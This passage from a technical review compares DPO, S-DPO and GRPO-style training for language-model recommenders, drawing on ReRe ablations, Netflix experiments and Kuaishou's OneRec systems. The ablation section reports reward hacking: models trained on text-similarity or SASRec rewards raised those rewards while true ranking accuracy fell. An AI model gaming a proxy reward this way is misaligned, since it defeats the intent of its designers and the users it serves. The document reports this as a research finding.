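A wrong item ranked first is now pushed down more than twice as hard as one ranked fourth. This weighting resembles S-DPO's focus on hard items, but it uses the model's actual ranking instead of changes since SFT.

When the right item is missing, the published formula would give four wrong items advantages of −1.64, 0.04, 0.64 and 0.95, so training would strongly raise the probability of the wrong item in last place. Tan and colleagues do not discuss this case, and their software may handle it differently.

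### What produces ReRe's gains

Tan and colleagues tested each part of the method on industrial products, starting from the untuned language model.

| How items are generated | Reward | HR@10 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sampling | Right or wrong | 0.1447 | 0.1044 |
| Sampling 24 items and keeping 16 varied ones | Right or wrong | 0.1540 | 0.1122 |
| Beam search | Right or wrong | 0.1705 | 0.1220 |
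| Beam search | With ranking term | 0.1707 | 0.1256 |
| Beam search | Similarity of the item's text to the right item | 0.0587 | 0.0394 |
| Beam search | Score from SASRec | 0.0889 | 0.0414 |

With ordinary sampling, GRPO did worse than S-DPO, which had an HR@10 of 0.1524. GRPO also did worse on toys, scoring 0.0820 against S-DPO's 0.0897. The model kept generating the same few items, and did so more as training progressed. Beam search fixed this repetition and brought most of the improvement.

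Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain ReRe's lead. ReRe also compares the right item with up to 15 strong competitors, while the S-DPO baseline used three random ones. Testing S-DPO with 15 rejected items from a new beam search at each step would show how much of the lead depends on GRPO.

ReRe doesn't identify false negatives among the model's best suggestions. We can't tell from its high scores whether this does harm, because the test counts only the item in the log. If training suppresses another film that the user would have enjoyed, HR@10 doesn't fall, and it may even rise because this frees a place in the list for the logged item.

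The rewards in the last two rows of the table, text similarity and SASRec scores, led to clear reward hacking. They kept rising during training while NDCG@10 fell, even though they can distinguish between wrong items and so should be more informative than a right-or-wrong rule. The model trained on SASRec's scores ended up less accurate than SASRec itself, which had an HR@10 of 0.1088.

The implicit reward can be misleading in the same way. When Tan and colleagues trained S-DPO on industrial products, the average margin between chosen and rejected items grew while NDCG@10 fell. On toys, the two agreed better, but NDCG@10 changed too little to confirm a link. The divergence may arise because randomly selected rejected items are easy to distinguish from chosen ones. Engineers should therefore track a ranking measure on held-out users, as well as the DPO loss, to decide when to stop training.

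### Whether to start from SFT

ReRe's largest gains came without an SFT stage. Training directly from the original language model raised HR@10 by 13% on toys and 10% on industrial products compared with starting from the SFT model. SFT helped only on Yelp, where it raised HR@10 from 0.0408 to 0.0499. Tan and colleagues suggest that pretraining text contains little about local businesses, so the model needs SFT to learn about them first.

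The starting point also affects how ReRe compares with DPO. Tan and colleagues report average gains of 27%, 12% and 9% over other methods, but the first two figures come from the version without SFT. When both methods start from SFT, ReRe scores 0.0992 to SPRec's 0.0920 on toys, 0.0499 to 0.0489 on Yelp, and 0.1546 to 0.1525 on industrial products. Only the difference on toys exceeds one standard error, and SPRec has the higher NDCG@10 on industrial products.

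It is unclear why SFT held the model back. SFT may leave the model too certain about a few items, so that beam search finds less useful competitors, but Tan and colleagues did not test this.

Larger models gave similar results. With Qwen2.5-7B, which has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest model, ReRe reached an HR@10 of 0.1679 on industrial products and D³ reached 0.1432. Both scores are slightly lower than with the smallest model, though ReRe generated only eight items per history in this test to save memory. The tests on larger models compared ReRe only with D³, not with DPO.

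ReRe and S-DPO take about the same time to train. On the toys dataset, ReRe took about four hours on eight GPUs and S-DPO took about three and a half.

Li and colleagues separately tested GRPO with eight generated items per history and a simple right-or-wrong reward. On musical instruments, GRPO reached an HR@10 of 0.1054, compared with 0.1004 for SFT, 0.1016 for S-DPO and 0.1091 for ILRec. Having the model write out its reasoning before naming an item raised GRPO's HR@10 only to 0.1062 and increased training time from 6.5 to 10.6 hours. GRPO's advantage over S-DPO was about 4%, far below ReRe's 25% on toys. This fits the finding that GRPO alone brings modest gains, but the two tests also used different datasets and language models.

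### New and familiar titles at Netflix

Whether SFT helps before reinforcement learning may depend on how familiar the recommended items are. In *LLM Reasoning for Cold-Start Item Recommendation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason about Netflix users and pick a title from 50 candidates. Forty candidates came from Netflix's production ranker, which made the task much harder than if they had been chosen at random. The other ten, which included the right answer, were titles launched after the model's training data ended.

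SFT trained the model on written chains of reasoning that had led to correct picks. GRPO gave a reward of 1 for a correct pick, −0.1 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer the software couldn't read. The table shows the relative gain over the untuned model in how often the first choice was right. The style of prompt was the same throughout. "Discovery" counts only plays of content that was new to the user.

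| Training | New titles, any play | New titles, discovery | Familiar titles, any play | Familiar titles, discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 22.5% | 0.2% | 17.3% | 15.2% |
| GRPO | 12.2% | 6.0% | 11.5% | 17.4% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.2% | 0.3% | 25.0% | 32.6% |

For familiar titles, SFT followed by GRPO worked best and beat the production ranker by about 7% on discovery, but the production ranker was far ahead on the any-play metric, at 96% above the untuned model. For new titles, adding GRPO after SFT removed most of the benefit of SFT. The training data contained no new titles, so a model that had learned the familiar ones well may have relied too much on them.

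The experiment did not include a DPO model. The paper justifies leaving it out by arguing that DPO depends on unrealistic assumptions and does worse in practice, but it did not test this claim on recommendation.

### Judging plays and skips

Another Netflix experiment gives stronger support for SFT followed by DPO. In *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*, Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a user would play something from a row of recommendations or skip the row. The model is meant to evaluate other recommenders before Netflix tests them on real users, not to generate recommendations itself.

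Without fine-tuning, the model predicted "play" three times as often as "skip" on data with equal numbers of both. It could also generate convincing explanations for either answer. Ziabari and colleagues used a language model to generate one explanation for a play and one for a skip in each of 1,246 cases. In 77% of cases, neither explanation contained a false claim about the user or the titles. For example, a user's recent comedies might support a play, while a longer history of dramas supports a skip.

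SFT used whichever of these explanations matched what the user did. DPO used that explanation as the chosen answer and the opposite one as the rejected answer. Ziabari and colleagues also trained models on the labels alone. The table shows the relative gain over the untuned model in macro-F1, which averages a score combining precision and recall over the two classes.

| Training | Label only | Explanation and label |
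|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.2% |
| SFT | 12.2% | 11.4% |
| DPO | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| SFT, then DPO | 30.6% | 32.2% |

The best model matched Netflix's production evaluator, which relies on many hand-built features, to within 0.1%. DPO contributed more than SFT, but running SFT before DPO added almost nine percentage points when the model had to explain its answer.

This task avoids most of the problems that DPO has in recommendation. Netflix recorded a skip only when a user scrolled past a row and played something further down, so the user probably saw what they rejected. The task also has only two labels, so a model can't lower the loss by moving probability to thousands of other items.

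With two labels, however, SFT is already a comparison. If s is a label's logit and the model gives almost no probability to anything else, the SFT loss for a play is

−ln π(play) = −ln σ( s_play − s_skip )

For the same example, the DPO loss subtracts the reference model's logit difference from the trained model's and multiplies the result by β. The SFT and DPO losses therefore push the same two logits apart. DPO's large lead on labels alone probably reflects how strongly each stage changed the model, including the choice of β, more than any information SFT lacked. This reasoning does not apply to the explanations, because they are long texts and SFT trains only on the correct one.

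### From DPO to reinforcement learning in industry

The short-video platform Kuaishou was an early large-scale user of DPO for recommendation. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang et al., 2025) describes a system that replaces the usual series of retrieval and ranking models with one generator. The generator takes the semantic IDs of videos a user has watched and outputs the IDs for a whole session, typically five to ten videos. Engineers first train it to reproduce sessions that users engaged with, such as those in which a user watched at least five of the videos.

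After supervised fine-tuning, OneRec applies DPO repeatedly. The model generates several sessions, or lists of videos, by beam search. A separate reward model predicts how much the user would like each list, and the best and worst become the chosen and rejected answers. The log can't supply such pairs because a real user sees only one list per request. But DPO was designed to work without a reward model, and any mistakes the reward model makes about users carry over into the training pairs. Watch time increased by 1.6% after Kuaishou deployed OneRec. This figure compares all of OneRec with the older system, so it doesn't show how much DPO contributed.

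Four months later, *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) described a version trained with reinforcement learning, using a loss called ECPO that is computed over groups of generated items. As in ReRe, beam search produced clearly better training groups than random sampling. The report on the earlier system helps explain the appeal of this change. When a reward model has already scored a large group of candidates, a DPO pair uses only two of them, while a group-based loss can learn from all the scores.

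Kuaishou's shopping service also trains its generator with reinforcement learning. In *OneMall*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the rewards from the service's live ranking model, which uses more detailed information about users and products than the generator does and is more accurate. The value of goods sold rose by 14.7% for product listings, 10.3% for short videos and 4.9% for live streams, though new product codes and a new network architecture also contributed to these gains.

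The open-source *MiniOneRec* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning, combining SFT on semantic IDs with GRPO and constrained beam search. It argues that preference losses such as DPO and S-DPO don't train the model on its own current output and may stop improving it too early.

Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically keep up with changing tastes, though. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes DPO and several later methods, including GRPO, as largely offline because they rely on fixed preference data or fixed sets of generated answers. It also criticizes systems such as OneRec for training in separate stages or combining SFT and reinforcement learning too simply, which makes them harder to adapt to a constant stream of new data.
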